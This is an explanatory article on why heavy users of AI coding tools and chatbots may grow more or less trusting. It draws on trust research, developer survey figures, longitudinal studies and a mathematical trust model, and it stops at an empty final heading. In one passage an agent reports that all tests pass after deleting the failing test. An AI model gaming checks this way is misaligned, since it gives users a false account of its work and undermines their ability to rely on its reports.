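# Why heavy users of capable AI tools sometimes grow less trusting over time

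## What it means to trust an AI tool

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, first examined trust in automation in autopilots, ships' navigation systems and the controllers of industrial plants. They wanted to know why operators relied too much on some machines and left others switched off. The same questions now arise for AI chatbots, coding assistants, and programs that carry out whole tasks on a person's computer. Some heavy users of these tools come to trust them less over time, while others stop checking the tools' output. Neither group represents all heavy users, since daily users often view AI more favourably than other people do.

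A software developer who works with an AI coding tool all day may say that she does not trust the code it writes. Yet she may also have switched off the prompts that let her approve each step, so the tool edits files and runs programs while she does something else. She might be careless, but her actions can also be consistent with what she says. To see how, we need to know what such a tool does and what "trust" refers to.

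### Agents, approvals and auto-approve

The developer's tool is an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. If she asks a chatbot about a bug, it replies with text, and nothing changes until she acts on the answer. A coding agent asked to fix the same bug searches the project's files, edits some, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again, perhaps through dozens of steps. At each step, the surrounding software can run the action immediately or wait for the user's approval.

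Microsoft's VS Code, a program in which many developers write software, lets users choose when an agent stops to ask permission. Its guide, *Manage approvals and permissions*, describes three levels. Under "Manual permissions", common commands that only read files run automatically, while riskier ones, such as those that delete files, wait for confirmation. Under "Assisted permissions", a second AI model assesses each action, and VS Code asks the user only about those the model does not approve. "Allow all" runs everything without confirmation. Auto-approve is the general name for settings that let an agent act without asking permission for each step. Developers also call it "yolo mode".

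The sandbox is a separate control that limits which files and network addresses the agent's commands can reach, even after the user has approved those commands. Sandboxes, restricted permissions and required approvals are all forms of containment, meaning limits on what an AI system can reach or do.

A user who skips the approval prompts can still supervise the agent by watching it work, interrupting it, or reading its changes afterwards. The *permission modes* page for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, recommends one mode to people who would rather review edits afterwards than approve them one at a time. Anthropic also points out that approving every action becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, by the software engineer Addy Osmani, describes developers who hand over a bounded task and then judge the evidence that comes back, such as passing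 tests, screenshots or the steps that reproduce a fault. The developer in the example may work this way. She doubts the output, so she plans to test the finished code anyway, and she would learn little about whether the program works from a prompt asking if the agent may edit line 40.

### Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour

Most of this research takes its definition of trust from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of work on people and machines. The paper defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation that involves uncertainty and vulnerability. "Agent" here means any person or machine that acts on someone's behalf, a wider sense than the one above. Hardly any trust is needed when either condition is missing. For example, the result of adding two numbers on a calculator is close to certain, and a bad rough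 sketch does no harm if nobody will use it.

Reliance is what a person does with the tool, such as accepting its output or letting it act. Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. They connect the two through a chain taken from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour. The person's intention also depends on her workload, the effort of setting the tool up, the risk she perceives and her confidence in her own ability. Even when she intends to use the tool, a lack of time or a wrong setting can keep her from doing so.

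People's trust in a tool and their reliance on it can move in opposite directions, partly because reliance also depends on self-confidence. In the studies that Lee and See review, operators with high self-confidence and low trust in the machine tended to use manual control, while those with low self-confidence tended to use the automatic controller. Similarly, a developer working in a programming language she barely knows may trust a coding agent less after catching several mistakes, yet hand over more of the work because she trusts her own code even less. A colleague who thinks highly of the agent may still write a short function by hand because explaining it would take longer.

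Interviews with students found the same combination of doubt and dependence. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), Pal, Duddu and colleagues asked eight graduate students in computer science to compare explanations of electrical engineering from people and from AI. The students thought teaching assistants were more credible but often avoided them for fear of looking incompetent. One called the AI "terrible at math" but also described it as the only option when stuck at two in the morning. Eight people's accounts of their own habits are enough to show that low trust and high reliance can coexist, but not how often they do. The paper also suggests that trust and reliance may operate independently, but the sample is too small to support that, and Lee and See's older review found that people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they do not. A looser connection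 between trust and reliance would fit both findings. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a paper on health information, cites experimental evidence that a task's complexity and uncertainty significantly affected how much people relied on an AI system but not how much they trusted it.

Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman instead define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which is closer to an intention than to an attitude. Lee and See call this the most widely used definition. By this definition, the developer arguably does trust her agent, whatever she says about it. Lee and See object that it confuses the effect of trust with the effects of workload, self-confidence and other influences on what people do. The objection matters especially for heavy users, because if letting an agent run counted as trusting it, nobody could ask whether people who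 distrust agents let them run anyway.

The distinction also determines what each kind of data can show. Questionnaires can measure the attitude, while usage records capture behaviour. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) observes that chatbot conversations document what users say next but leave their private beliefs largely unobserved. Default settings make it even harder to infer trust from behaviour. When Anthropic published its study of agents in February 2026, Claude Code required users to approve each action by default, so anyone who ran it without approval prompts had chosen to. In recent versions, according to Claude Code's documentation, most sessions start in an "auto mode" in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place. A session without approval prompts may now mean only that the user never changed the setting.

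### What trust rests on

Lee and See sort the grounds of trust into performance, process and purpose.

Performance is what the tool does, including its record so far. A user whose agent has correctly fixed nineteen of the last twenty bugs has a reason to trust it based on performance.

Process is how the tool works and whether its method suits the task. Two agents might each report that all tests now pass, when one found and fixed the cause of the fault and the other deleted the failing test. Their performance looks equal from the reports alone, but a user who reads the changes has good reason to trust the second agent less, on this task and on others.

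Purpose concerns why the designers built the tool and whether its use fits what they intended. A patient may trust a health chatbot because she believes its maker designed it to inform people like her. She may lose that trust on learning that the maker earns money from the medicines it recommends, even if every answer so far has been accurate. Lee and See hold that automation has no intentions of its own and embodies those of its designers. They add that people may still attribute motives to machines that take on human characteristics, as chatbots do with speech.

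People also infer one ground for trust from another. Someone who has watched an agent succeed for weeks infers that its methods are sound, and if she then finds that it deleted a test, the conflict between that inference and what she found itself damages her trust. Lee and See conclude that trust can be quite stable when it has several grounds and volatile when it has only one. The grounds may also change with experience. A new user has no record of the tool's work and may start from the maker's description of what it is for. After a year of daily work she has thousands of observations of her own, so her trust rests on different grounds even if its level has stayed the same.

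### Trust that fits the tool, and trust that does not

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the tool is on the task at hand. Overtrust is trust above that level, and undertrust, which Lee and See call "distrust", is trust below it.

Suppose an agent gets 90 percent of its changes right on web pages and 60 percent on database code, and a developer expects 90 percent everywhere. Her trust is calibrated for web pages and too high for databases. If she learns from experience to expect 60 percent on database code, her trust has fallen and become more accurate. If one bad database failure leads her to expect 60 percent on everything, she undertrusts the agent on web pages. Someone who saw only that her trust had dropped could not tell these cases apart. Lee and See use "functional specificity" for how closely trust attaches to particular functions of a system, and "temporal specificity"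 for how closely it follows changes in capability over time. Both are hard to achieve with AI tools because one product handles very different tasks and its maker may replace the underlying model several times a year.

Overtrust and undertrust are errors of attitude. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call the matching errors of behaviour misuse, which is overreliance on automation, and disuse, which is neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See give examples of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Overtrust tends to produce misuse, and undertrust disuse, but the student at two in the morning who copies an answer she doubts is misusing the tool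 without overtrusting it.

Parasuraman and Riley also describe automation "abuse", in which designers and managers automate work without properly considering the effects on the people who do it. A plausible modern example is an employer who requires staff to use an agent and leaves them no time to review its work. How much those employees use the agent is a poor measure of how much they trust it.

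A high acceptance rate does not prove misuse either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, warns that counting how often people follow an AI system's advice does not distinguish following good advice from following bad advice. To tell the difference, researchers have to know which advice was correct.

Complacency means checking an automated system too little because it has usually worked, as when the developer approves an agent's changes unread after a month without trouble. Automation bias means following a machine's advice despite contrary evidence, as when she accepts the agent's diagnosis although the server's log contradicts it. It also includes missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when she overlooks a security hole because an automated reviewer raised no warning. Researchers had mostly studied complacency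 and automation bias separately until *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed them together. The paper found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. People who let an agent run in the background are ordinarily in that situation.

### Who is a heavy user, and what counts as less trusting

"Heavy user" can mean someone who uses a tool for many hours a day, started using it long ago, gives it a lot of autonomy, or is senior in their profession. The same person often ranks high on one of these measures and low on another. A graduate in her first job may spend eight hours a day with an agent, while a chief engineer with thirty years' experience has tried one twice. Someone who opened a chatbot account in 2023 and asks the chatbot one question a week has used it for a long time, but not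 much. Anthropic measures experience by the number of sessions on an account, which reflects both how long a person has used the product and how often.

Below, a heavy user is someone who uses AI tools for hours a day or over many sessions, whatever their job title. The definition leaves out how much autonomy users give a tool, because that is a form of reliance, which experience might change. A claim that trust falls over time is about the same people as they keep using a tool, so comparing frequent and infrequent users on a single date cannot establish it.

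"Less trusting" can also describe several different attitudes and behaviours. In attitude, a person may doubt a tool's accuracy, expecting more of its answers to be wrong. She may also doubt the intentions behind it, which for a commercial product usually means doubting the company, even if she finds the answers excellent. In behaviour, she may check more, by reading every change or running extra tests, or restrict more, by withdrawing permissions or confining the agent to a sandbox. She can do more of either while her estimate of the tool's accuracy stays the same. A developer who moves from a hobby project to a hospital's records system will probably check more because mistakes there can do more harm. She may restrict an agent for a similar reason, since an error rate that is tolerable in a program that suggests text may not be tolerable in one that can delete a database.

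Sometimes the user's employer imposes the restriction. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (June 2026) announced that company administrators could stop its coding tools from skipping permission prompts. A developer at such a company may have to approve more steps than before, even though her opinion of the agent hasn't changed. A user can also tighten one control while loosening another. If she turns on VS Code's sandbox and then selects "Allow all", she limits what the agent's commands can reach but stops approving its steps.

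## Whether heavy users trust AI tools less

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has asked about AI tools in its annual survey since 2023. *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (Stack Overflow, 2025) reported that more developers were using the tools but trust in them had fallen. Different people answer the survey each year, so the decline doesn't show that using AI made developers distrust it. Where Stack Overflow has separated frequent users from infrequent ones, the frequent users were more positive.

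### The survey answers from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, 3 percent of respondents highly trusted the accuracy of AI tools and 39 percent somewhat trusted it, according to TechRepublic's *Stack Overflow's 2023 Developer Survey*. Another 31 percent were neutral and 27 percent distrusted it, according to Wright's *Developers* (2023). In Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), almost the same share trusted AI output and slightly more distrusted it. The shares changed much more in 2025, when 33 percent trusted its accuracy and 46 percent distrusted it, according to the survey's AI section, as quoted in ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026).

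| Year | Trust accuracy | Neither | Distrust accuracy | Favourable towards AI tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 42% | 31% | 27% | 77% |
| 2024 | 43% | 27% | 30% | 72% |
| 2025 | 33% | about 21% | 46% | 60% |

Trust barely changed in the first year and dropped ten points in the second. Favourability, a broader measure of whether developers like having AI tools in their work, fell in both years.

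The table has no comparable row for 2026 because Stack Overflow (2026) replaced the old scale with a question about when people trust AI output. Of the 14,304 people who answered, 48.0 percent trusted the output when they could easily verify it, the largest group. Another 16.3 percent trusted it for many tasks but not for important work decisions, and the same share trusted it only for low-risk work. In the remaining groups, 12.3 percent did not trust it for most work tasks, and 6.6 percent trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions.

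Stack Overflow added together every answer except the last and concluded that more than 87 percent had some trust in AI, "a huge increase from 31% last year". That total includes people who trust AI only with low-risk work, some of whom might well have chosen "somewhat distrust" on the old scale. Adding up only the two answers for trusting AI with many tasks gives 23 percent, which could be reported as a fall from the previous year's 33 percent.

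The most popular answer is especially hard to classify as trust or distrust, because a quick, conclusive check removes most of the uncertainty that makes trust necessary. A developer who accepts code only after it passes a good test may trust the test more than the tool. She could have held the same opinion in 2024 or 2025, and given the same answer then if it had been an option.

### Why the yearly figures do not compare

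Sources give three different figures for trust in 2025. Besides the 33 percent, ADTmag cites a Stack Overflow analysis in which trust fell from 40 percent to 29, and the 2026 results page puts the 2025 figure at 31 percent. The 40 and 29 percent figures may leave out people who "highly" trust AI. In 2024, 40.3 percent "somewhat" trusted it, and subtracting the 3 percent with high trust from the 2025 total of 33 percent leaves about 30. The 31 percent may be a copying error, since it matches the share of developers whom Stack Overflow called sceptical in 2024.

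Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) also cautions that the 2025 survey introduced a neutral option, which redistributed the answers. This claim seems to be mistaken, because the 2024 table already has a row for people who neither trust nor distrust AI output (26.6 percent), and Wright reports a neutral group for 2023.

A more serious problem is that the 2023 and 2024 trust results seem to cover different groups. In 2024, 60,907 people told Stack Overflow whether they used AI tools, and 61.8 percent of them, or about 37,600, said they did. Nearly the same number, 37,302, answered the trust question, so Stack Overflow apparently asked it only of current users. The 2023 results, according to TechRepublic, also included people who planned to use AI tools.

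The 2025 average of 33 percent seems to include people who did not use AI at all. Stack Overflow (2025) found that 47.1 percent of respondents used AI tools daily, 17.7 percent weekly and 13.7 percent monthly or less, which leaves 21.5 percent who did not use them. According to Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), 49 percent of daily users and 30 percent of weekly users in that survey trusted AI. Daily users made up 60 percent of AI users and weekly users 23 percent, so even if no infrequent user trusted AI, 36 percent of all users would. The average for the whole survey could be lower than that only if it included people with very low trust, such as non-users.

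If infrequent users trusted AI as much as weekly users did, the average among all users would be 41 percent. Trust among users therefore probably lay somewhere between 36 and 41 percent in 2025, against 43 percent in 2024. The fall shrinks from ten points to between two and seven. (The calculation assumes that the people who answered the trust question used AI about as often as those who answered the usage question, and that both sets of figures count "somewhat" and "highly" trusting people together.)

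The favourability figures may have the same problem. In 2024, 45,873 people answered that question, close to the number who used AI tools or planned to. If the 2025 question went to everybody, it also included the 16.2 percent who had no plans to use AI. If none of them was favourable, the 2025 figure without them would be 71 percent, almost the same as the year before. Some of them must have been favourable, so 71 percent is an upper limit, but a good part of the 12-point fall could come from counting people who were left out in 2024.

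In 2026 the respondents changed again. Only 0.5 percent picked the answer for people who were unsure or did not use AI, so nearly everyone in the trust table is a user. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) lists other changes to the survey, including a new question about AI use and a new way of identifying professional developers. It also warns that respondents choose to take part and that frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey. Trust varies so much between countries that a change in where respondents come from could by itself move the average. Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) puts trust at 56 percent in India, 28 percent in the United States and 22 percent in Germany.

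### Daily users trust AI more than occasional users

The gap between daily and weekly users in 2025, 49 percent against 30, is larger than the fall in the overall average that year. Other figures point in the same direction. In February 2026 Stack Overflow surveyed almost 900 of its users, with questions it had designed in partnership with the AI company OpenAI. Weekly users were more likely than daily users to name a lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with AI, by 47 percent to 38. And in Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 71 percent of daily users viewed AI favourably, compared with 62 percent of all respondents. (The 71 percent measures liking rather than trust, and a developer can like a tool that she checks line by line.)

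Researchers from two Google teams found a similar connection. One of the teams, DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), surveys software professionals. In *Fostering Developers' Trust in AI*, the researchers report that developers who trust generative AI use it more, a finding that recurred inside and outside the company.

DORA reports less trust in AI than Stack Overflow does, largely because of wording. In 2024, DORA reported that 24 percent of respondents trusted AI-generated code "a lot" or "a great deal". According to DORA's *Survey Questions*, the question covers the previous three months and also allows the answers "somewhat", "a little" and "not at all", so the 24 percent leaves out everyone who said "somewhat". Stack Overflow's figure for the same year was 43 percent, but almost all of those respondents "somewhat" trusted AI, and only 2.7 percent trusted it highly. The developers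 in the two surveys could therefore be very similar.

Frequent use and trust could go together because people come to trust a tool they use a lot, because people who trust a tool use it more, or because people who stop trusting it cut back. The last possibility would hide the decline in question. For example, a developer who used an assistant every day in 2024, lost confidence in it, and by 2025 opened it once a week would appear in the 2025 survey as a weekly user with low trust. Her loss of trust would not show up among the daily users, even though she had been one. The higher trust of daily users therefore counts against the idea that heavy use generally makes people distrustful, but it cannot rule out that heavy use does so for a sizeable minority.

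Years of experience in the profession are a separate matter from heavy use of AI. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports that in 2025, 20 percent of experienced developers highly distrusted AI, while only 3 percent highly trusted it. In Stack Overflow's February 2026 survey, experienced developers were the most likely to distrust AI, but 56 percent used it at work every day, compared with 59 percent of mid-career developers and 68 percent of those early in their careers. Heavier use can hardly explain their distrust. They may judge code differently, work on systems where mistakes do more harm, or have come to AI late and unconvinced.

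### How the average can fall when nobody loses trust

When new people start using a technology, they change the average opinion of its users even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose an AI tool has two kinds of user, enthusiasts who wanted it and reluctant users who did not. In the first year, 80 percent of users are enthusiasts. The tool is trusted by 50 percent of the enthusiasts and 20 percent of the reluctant users. By the second year, many more reluctant people have started using it. Both groups have had good experiences, and trust has risen by five percentage points in each.

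| | Enthusiasts | Reluctant users | All users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year 1: share of users | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Year 1: share who trust the tool | 50% | 20% | 44% |
| Year 2: share of users | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Year 2: share who trust the tool | 55% | 25% | 37% |

The first year's average is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 20 = 44 percent, and the second year's is 0.4 × 55 + 0.6 × 25 = 37 percent. Average trust fell seven points even though it rose in both groups, an effect statisticians call Simpson's paradox. A journalist who saw only the last column would write that users were losing trust, and the tool's maker might look for a fault that had made the tool worse.

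The shift in the Stack Overflow data is smaller than the one in the example, but still large. Stack Overflow found that 44 percent of respondents used AI tools in 2023, 62 percent in 2024 and 79 percent in 2025. If everyone who used AI in 2024 was still using it a year later, newcomers made up about a fifth of the 2025 users. If 20 percent of these newcomers trusted AI output and trust among earlier users stayed at 43 percent, trust among all users would fall to 38 percent without any individual losing trust. That is in the middle of the range calculated above for 2025.

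This does not prove that newcomers caused the fall, because nobody has published trust figures for new and old users separately. The share of people using AI also rose by 18 points between 2023 and 2024, but trust did not change. Perhaps the first wave of newcomers was more enthusiastic than the second, or earlier users' trust rose enough to offset the newcomers' lower trust. Yearly averages can't distinguish these possibilities. Researchers have to survey the same people more than once to find out whether an individual's trust falls.

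### Students who used Copilot for ten days

In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) studied how trust in GitHub Copilot changed among 71 students in an advanced software engineering course at the University of California, San Diego. Copilot suggests code and answers questions about a project. About half of the students had never used it.

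The students filled in a six-item questionnaire about their trust in Copilot. They then attended a lecture in which the instructor explained how language models work, showed cases where Copilot was right and wrong, and had them try it on a small task. At the end of the lecture, they answered the questionnaire again and said whether their trust had changed. Next, they had about ten days to use Copilot to add a feature to an existing program of roughly 23,500 lines, and they completed a third survey when they handed in their work.

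| Change the students reported | After the lecture | After the project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust increased | 49.3% | 39.4% |
| No change | 33.8% | 23.9% |
| Trust decreased | 16.9% | 36.6% |

Falls in trust were more than twice as common after the project as after the lecture, and a statistical test suggests the difference between the two stages was not due to chance (p = 0.03). Still, slightly more students gained trust during the project (28) than lost it (26). Among students who had used Copilot before the course, equal numbers gained and lost trust.

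Average questionnaire scores also rose slightly. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement with "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" went from 2.96 before the lecture to 3.08 after it and 3.15 after the project. That rise is not statistically significant. The clearest gain during the project was in agreement that Copilot's output was as good as a highly competent person's, which rose from 2.86 to 3.14. Students who reported losing trust were comparing themselves with the start of the project, so they could have ended up no lower than where they began the course. Of the 26 students who lost trust during the project, 14 had gained it during the lecture. Some of them may have lost only the extra confidence they had gained from a favorable demonstration.

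Students whose trust rose mentioned correct code most often, while those whose trust fell mentioned incorrect code and having to do part of the work themselves. Shah and colleagues think the project exposed more of Copilot's shortcomings because it was a bigger task than the one in the lecture. If so, the time spent with Copilot may have mattered less than the difficulty of the work. Separating the two effects would require giving some students ten days of easy tasks.

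The researchers analysed only students who had answered all three surveys and did not say how many others had started. If disillusioned students were more likely to skip the last survey, the study would undercount the falls in trust. The researchers acknowledge that the instructor's introduction might also have worked as an endorsement. Ten days with a 2025 version of Copilot doesn't make anyone a heavy user. The study does show that the same tool, on the same assignment, can leave one student more trusting and another less.

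### Professional engineers over six months

Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, followed people who come closer to heavy use. In October 2024 they surveyed 158 professional software engineers who used AI assistants, and 95 of them (60 percent) completed a second questionnaire in April 2025. More than half of the respondents used AI every day in both rounds.

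The engineers who dropped out did not differ significantly from those who stayed in gender, experience, role, programming language, company size or country. This gives some reassurance that dropout did not skew the results, but the comparison did not include their opinion of AI. The second questionnaire also screened out anyone who was not using AI at the time, so the results would have excluded engineers who had given up on their assistants. However, only four of the 111 people who responded in April reported not using AI.

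Vella and Blincoe did not report a trust scale, so their study doesn't show how many engineers came to trust AI less. Several of their other measures bear on the question, but they moved in different directions. The share of engineers who ranked output quality as their top concern about AI assistants fell from 44 to 36 percent, while the share who ranked maintainability (how easily people can understand and change the code later) first rose from 3 to 19 percent. Some engineers seem to have become less worried about the code's initial quality and more worried about maintaining it. An engineer with that worry trusts the tool less for a system that has to last ten years, but perhaps just as much for a script she will delete tomorrow.

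Their work also shifted from writing code towards reviewing, testing and debugging it. This doesn't necessarily mean they trusted the tools less. If an assistant writes twice as much code, its user has twice as much to review, even if she trusts the assistant as much as before.

The engineers described trust more directly in their written answers, and they disagreed. One recalled that six months earlier they had used the tools "a lot more cautiously with a lot more fact checking". Another said that time spent on questions such as "is this code correct" had gone up. Vella and Blincoe found both kinds of account in the April answers but did not count how many there were of each.

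The share of engineers who said AI had worsened at least one of mental effort, the speed of feedback or their ability to concentrate without interruption rose from 14 to 27 percent between the two survey rounds. Yet 84 percent felt more productive with AI in both rounds, and nobody switched to saying it had made them less productive. Some engineers were finding AI useful but increasingly unpleasant to work with. Readers of a survey that measured only how favourably engineers viewed AI might mistake frustration with constant interruptions for disillusionment with the tool's accuracy.

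The study is also harder to read as a record of growing familiarity because many of the engineers were judging different tools in April from those they had judged in October. Over the six months, 82 percent changed the combination of assistants they used, and the average number per person rose from 1.9 to 2.9.

### Compulsory use, fear for jobs and burnout

Some developers may have lost trust for reasons that have little to do with the tools' mistakes, such as pressure from employers to use AI. Writing about the skills developers were learning in 2026, Stack Overflow remarked that everybody "is being asked to get onboard or get left behind". That is a comment on the industry's mood, not a measurement, but compulsory use would produce the pattern in the invented example, because it turns reluctant people into users. It could also lower trust in people who would have liked the tool if they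 had chosen it. In one small counterexample, the San Diego students had to use Copilot for a course project, and their average trust did not fall. But students who will finish an assignment in ten days may mind compulsory use less than employees whose manager tracks how often they use a tool.

Fear of losing one's job is a weaker explanation for the drop in trust in 2025. Stack Overflow found that the share of developers who did not see AI as a threat to their job fell from 68 to 64 percent that year, while the share who distrusted AI's accuracy rose by about 15 points. Among people learning to code, it found that the share who saw a threat stayed at 15.0 percent and the share who did not rose from 57.9 to 63.6 percent, but their reported trust fell from 49.1 to 37.4 percent.

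There is also reason to expect that fear for jobs affects trust in AI's accuracy less than it affects general goodwill toward AI. The developers with most to fear are those who believe AI does their work well, so they would trust its performance while doubting the purposes of the people who sell it or the managers who buy it. *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* (Cawley, October 2026) reported growing distrust among developers about how AI may affect their jobs.

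The same article reported a rise in burnout. Exhausted people may rate everything at work lower, including AI, and they have less patience for correcting a tool's mistakes. In the 2026 survey, 33 percent of respondents were unhappy at work and 22 percent were happy, which Stack Overflow described as worse than the year before. If unhappiness at work generally lowered people's opinions of AI, favourability should have dropped too. Instead it rose two points from 2025, to 62 percent, although the respondents may have differed too much between the two years for that rise to be meaningful.

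Burnout could also result from using AI. Some engineers told Vella and Blincoe that AI made it harder to concentrate, and difficulties like that might wear people down over time. DORA's questionnaire covers both burnout and trust in AI-generated code, so its data could show whether people who report burnout also report low trust. Researchers would have to follow those people over time to show which came first.

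### Which groups show a real decline

The strongest evidence that individuals lose trust as they use a tool comes from the San Diego students. More than a third said their trust had fallen over ten days, and they were comparing their own opinions at two points rather than answering for developers in general. But slightly more said their trust had risen, so the class as a whole did not become less trusting. Some professional engineers described checking AI output more than they used to and others described checking it less, but there are no figures for either group.

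The Stack Overflow surveys suggest that trust among developers who use AI fell modestly between 2024 and 2025, probably by two to seven points. This may be because less trusting people had started using AI by then. Trust among learners fell by almost 12 points, but this may be mostly because the 2024 figure appears to cover only AI users, while the 2025 figure includes the 27 percent of learners who did not use AI. If one in ten of those non-users trusted AI output, then about 47 percent of the learners who used AI trusted it, hardly less than the year before. One in ten is a guess, but a reasonable one, because the 2025 average of 33 percent implies that only about 13 percent of infrequent users and non-users combined trusted AI.

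Developers with long careers had low trust in AI in 2025, and professionals trusted it less than learners did in 2024 (42 percent versus 49 percent). Each comparison covers only one point in time, so neither shows that using the tools made experienced people less trusting.

Stack Overflow's surveys have not measured a decline in trust among daily users, because they have no comparable figure from another year for the 49 percent recorded in 2025. The 2024 survey recorded whether people used AI but not how often, and the 2026 survey changed the trust question. The 2026 survey did identify people who are heavy users by any definition, since a third of daily users worked with AI for four hours or more a day. Stack Overflow publishes individual answers, so researchers can compare that group's trust with everyone else's. That comparison would still miss anyone who used to spend four hours a day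 with an AI tool and no longer does.

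## How successes and failures change trust

The San Diego students who gained trust in Copilot may have seen different results from those who lost it, or started with different expectations. Both matter because trust develops through a cycle that repeats with every task. A developer starts with an expectation, perhaps from advertising, a colleague or an older tool. She gives an agent a bug to fix and sees whether the fix works. The result raises or lowers her expectation, which influences whether she gives the agent the next bug or fixes it herself.

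Her decision whether to keep using the agent also affects what she can find out later. If she gives up on it, she sees no more of its results, and her low opinion can last long after the maker has corrected the fault. Too much trust is easier to correct because she keeps seeing results, as long as she notices when the agent gets something wrong.

### What people expect at the start

Many people at first expect a machine to be nearly perfect. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain, with help from an automated aid. The students initially considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids.

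In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) measured how accurate people expected forecasts to be. They described a statistical model that ranked the 50 US states by number of departing airline passengers, and asked people how many states it would rank exactly right. People who had seen no forecasts guessed 30.4 on average, but the model got only 6.0 right. They also expected human forecasters to get 16.7 right, when people actually managed 2.2. People may therefore overestimate machines partly because they overestimate how predictable the world is.

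People can also be drawn to AI without expecting it to be accurate. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* that people who knew less about AI were usually more inclined to use it. In one study, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test about AI and then rated how much they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (handing in its text unchanged). Students who answered ten more questions correctly gave ratings about half a point lower on average.

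In a survey of 1,000 people, Tully and colleagues found that those who knew less about AI rated it as less capable and feared it more, but also found it more magical and felt more awe, which helped to explain their interest in it. If regular use teaches people how AI works, their awe might fade even if the tool never fails. The studies don't show this happening, because they compared different people rather than following the same ones over time. But people who knew more about AI were keener to use it for tasks that don't seem to need distinctly human qualities such as humour or emotion. Debugging is arguably one of those tasks, so developers who know more about AI may well be keener to use it for their work.

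### Why one failure can outweigh many successes

*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) presents a mathematical model of trust based on findings from earlier experiments. One finding was that failures usually change trust more than successes do. Another was that a person's trust at any moment depends heavily on their trust just before, so the damage from a failure carries over into later tasks. Trust also tends to stabilize as a person keeps working with the same machine.

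We should expect some imbalance between failures and successes in anyone who learns from evidence. A developer who expects an agent to succeed 95 percent of the time learns little from another success, but a failure surprises her. She would therefore react more strongly to failures even if she gave every result the same weight. People who give failures extra weight react more strongly still, and the model treats the two effects separately.

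In the model, trust is a number between 0 and 1, calculated from two running totals. The first, α, stands for good experiences with the machine, and the second, β, for bad ones:

trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds w_s to α, and each failure adds w_f to β. The starting values of α and β represent what the person believed before she used the machine. If they are large, she held her opinion firmly, and each new result moves it less.

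Suppose a developer starts with α = 19 and β = 1, which gives a trust of 19/20, or 0.95. Her agent succeeds on 90 percent of tasks. Failures weigh twice as much with her as successes, so w_s is 1 and w_f is 2. If the first task succeeds, her trust rises only slightly, to 20/21, or 0.952. If it fails, her trust drops to 19/22, or 0.864. After that failure she would need 38 successes in a row to get back to 0.95, and her agent has only about a 2 percent chance of producing them.

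If exactly nine out of ten tasks succeed, her trust develops as follows.

| Tasks | Successes | Failures | α | β | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 28 | 3 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 64 | 11 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 109 | 21 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 919 | 201 | 0.82 |

Over many tasks the starting values stop mattering, and trust settles at a level that depends only on the machine's reliability, r, and the two weights:

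r·w_s / (r·w_s + (1 − r)·w_f) = (0.9 × 1) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) = 0.9 / 1.1 ≈ 0.82

The developer's trust starts five points above the agent's true reliability and ends eight points below it. It is almost exactly right around the tenth task, but then it keeps falling. If she had given failures and successes the same weight, the formula would reduce to r, and her trust would have settled at 0.90. Her trust would still have fallen, so a fall in trust does not by itself show that someone is overreacting to errors.

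The same agent can make a sceptic more trusting. A colleague who starts at 0.30 (α = 6, β = 14) and sees the same results would reach 0.74 after 100 tasks and end up at the same 0.82, if he kept using the agent despite his doubts. In this model, heavy use brings people's levels of trust closer together, and whether it raises or lowers someone's trust depends mostly on where they started. Heavy use also reduces the effect of each failure. After 100 tasks, another failure would lower the developer's trust by about one point, compared with nearly nine at the beginning.

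### How well the model fits real people

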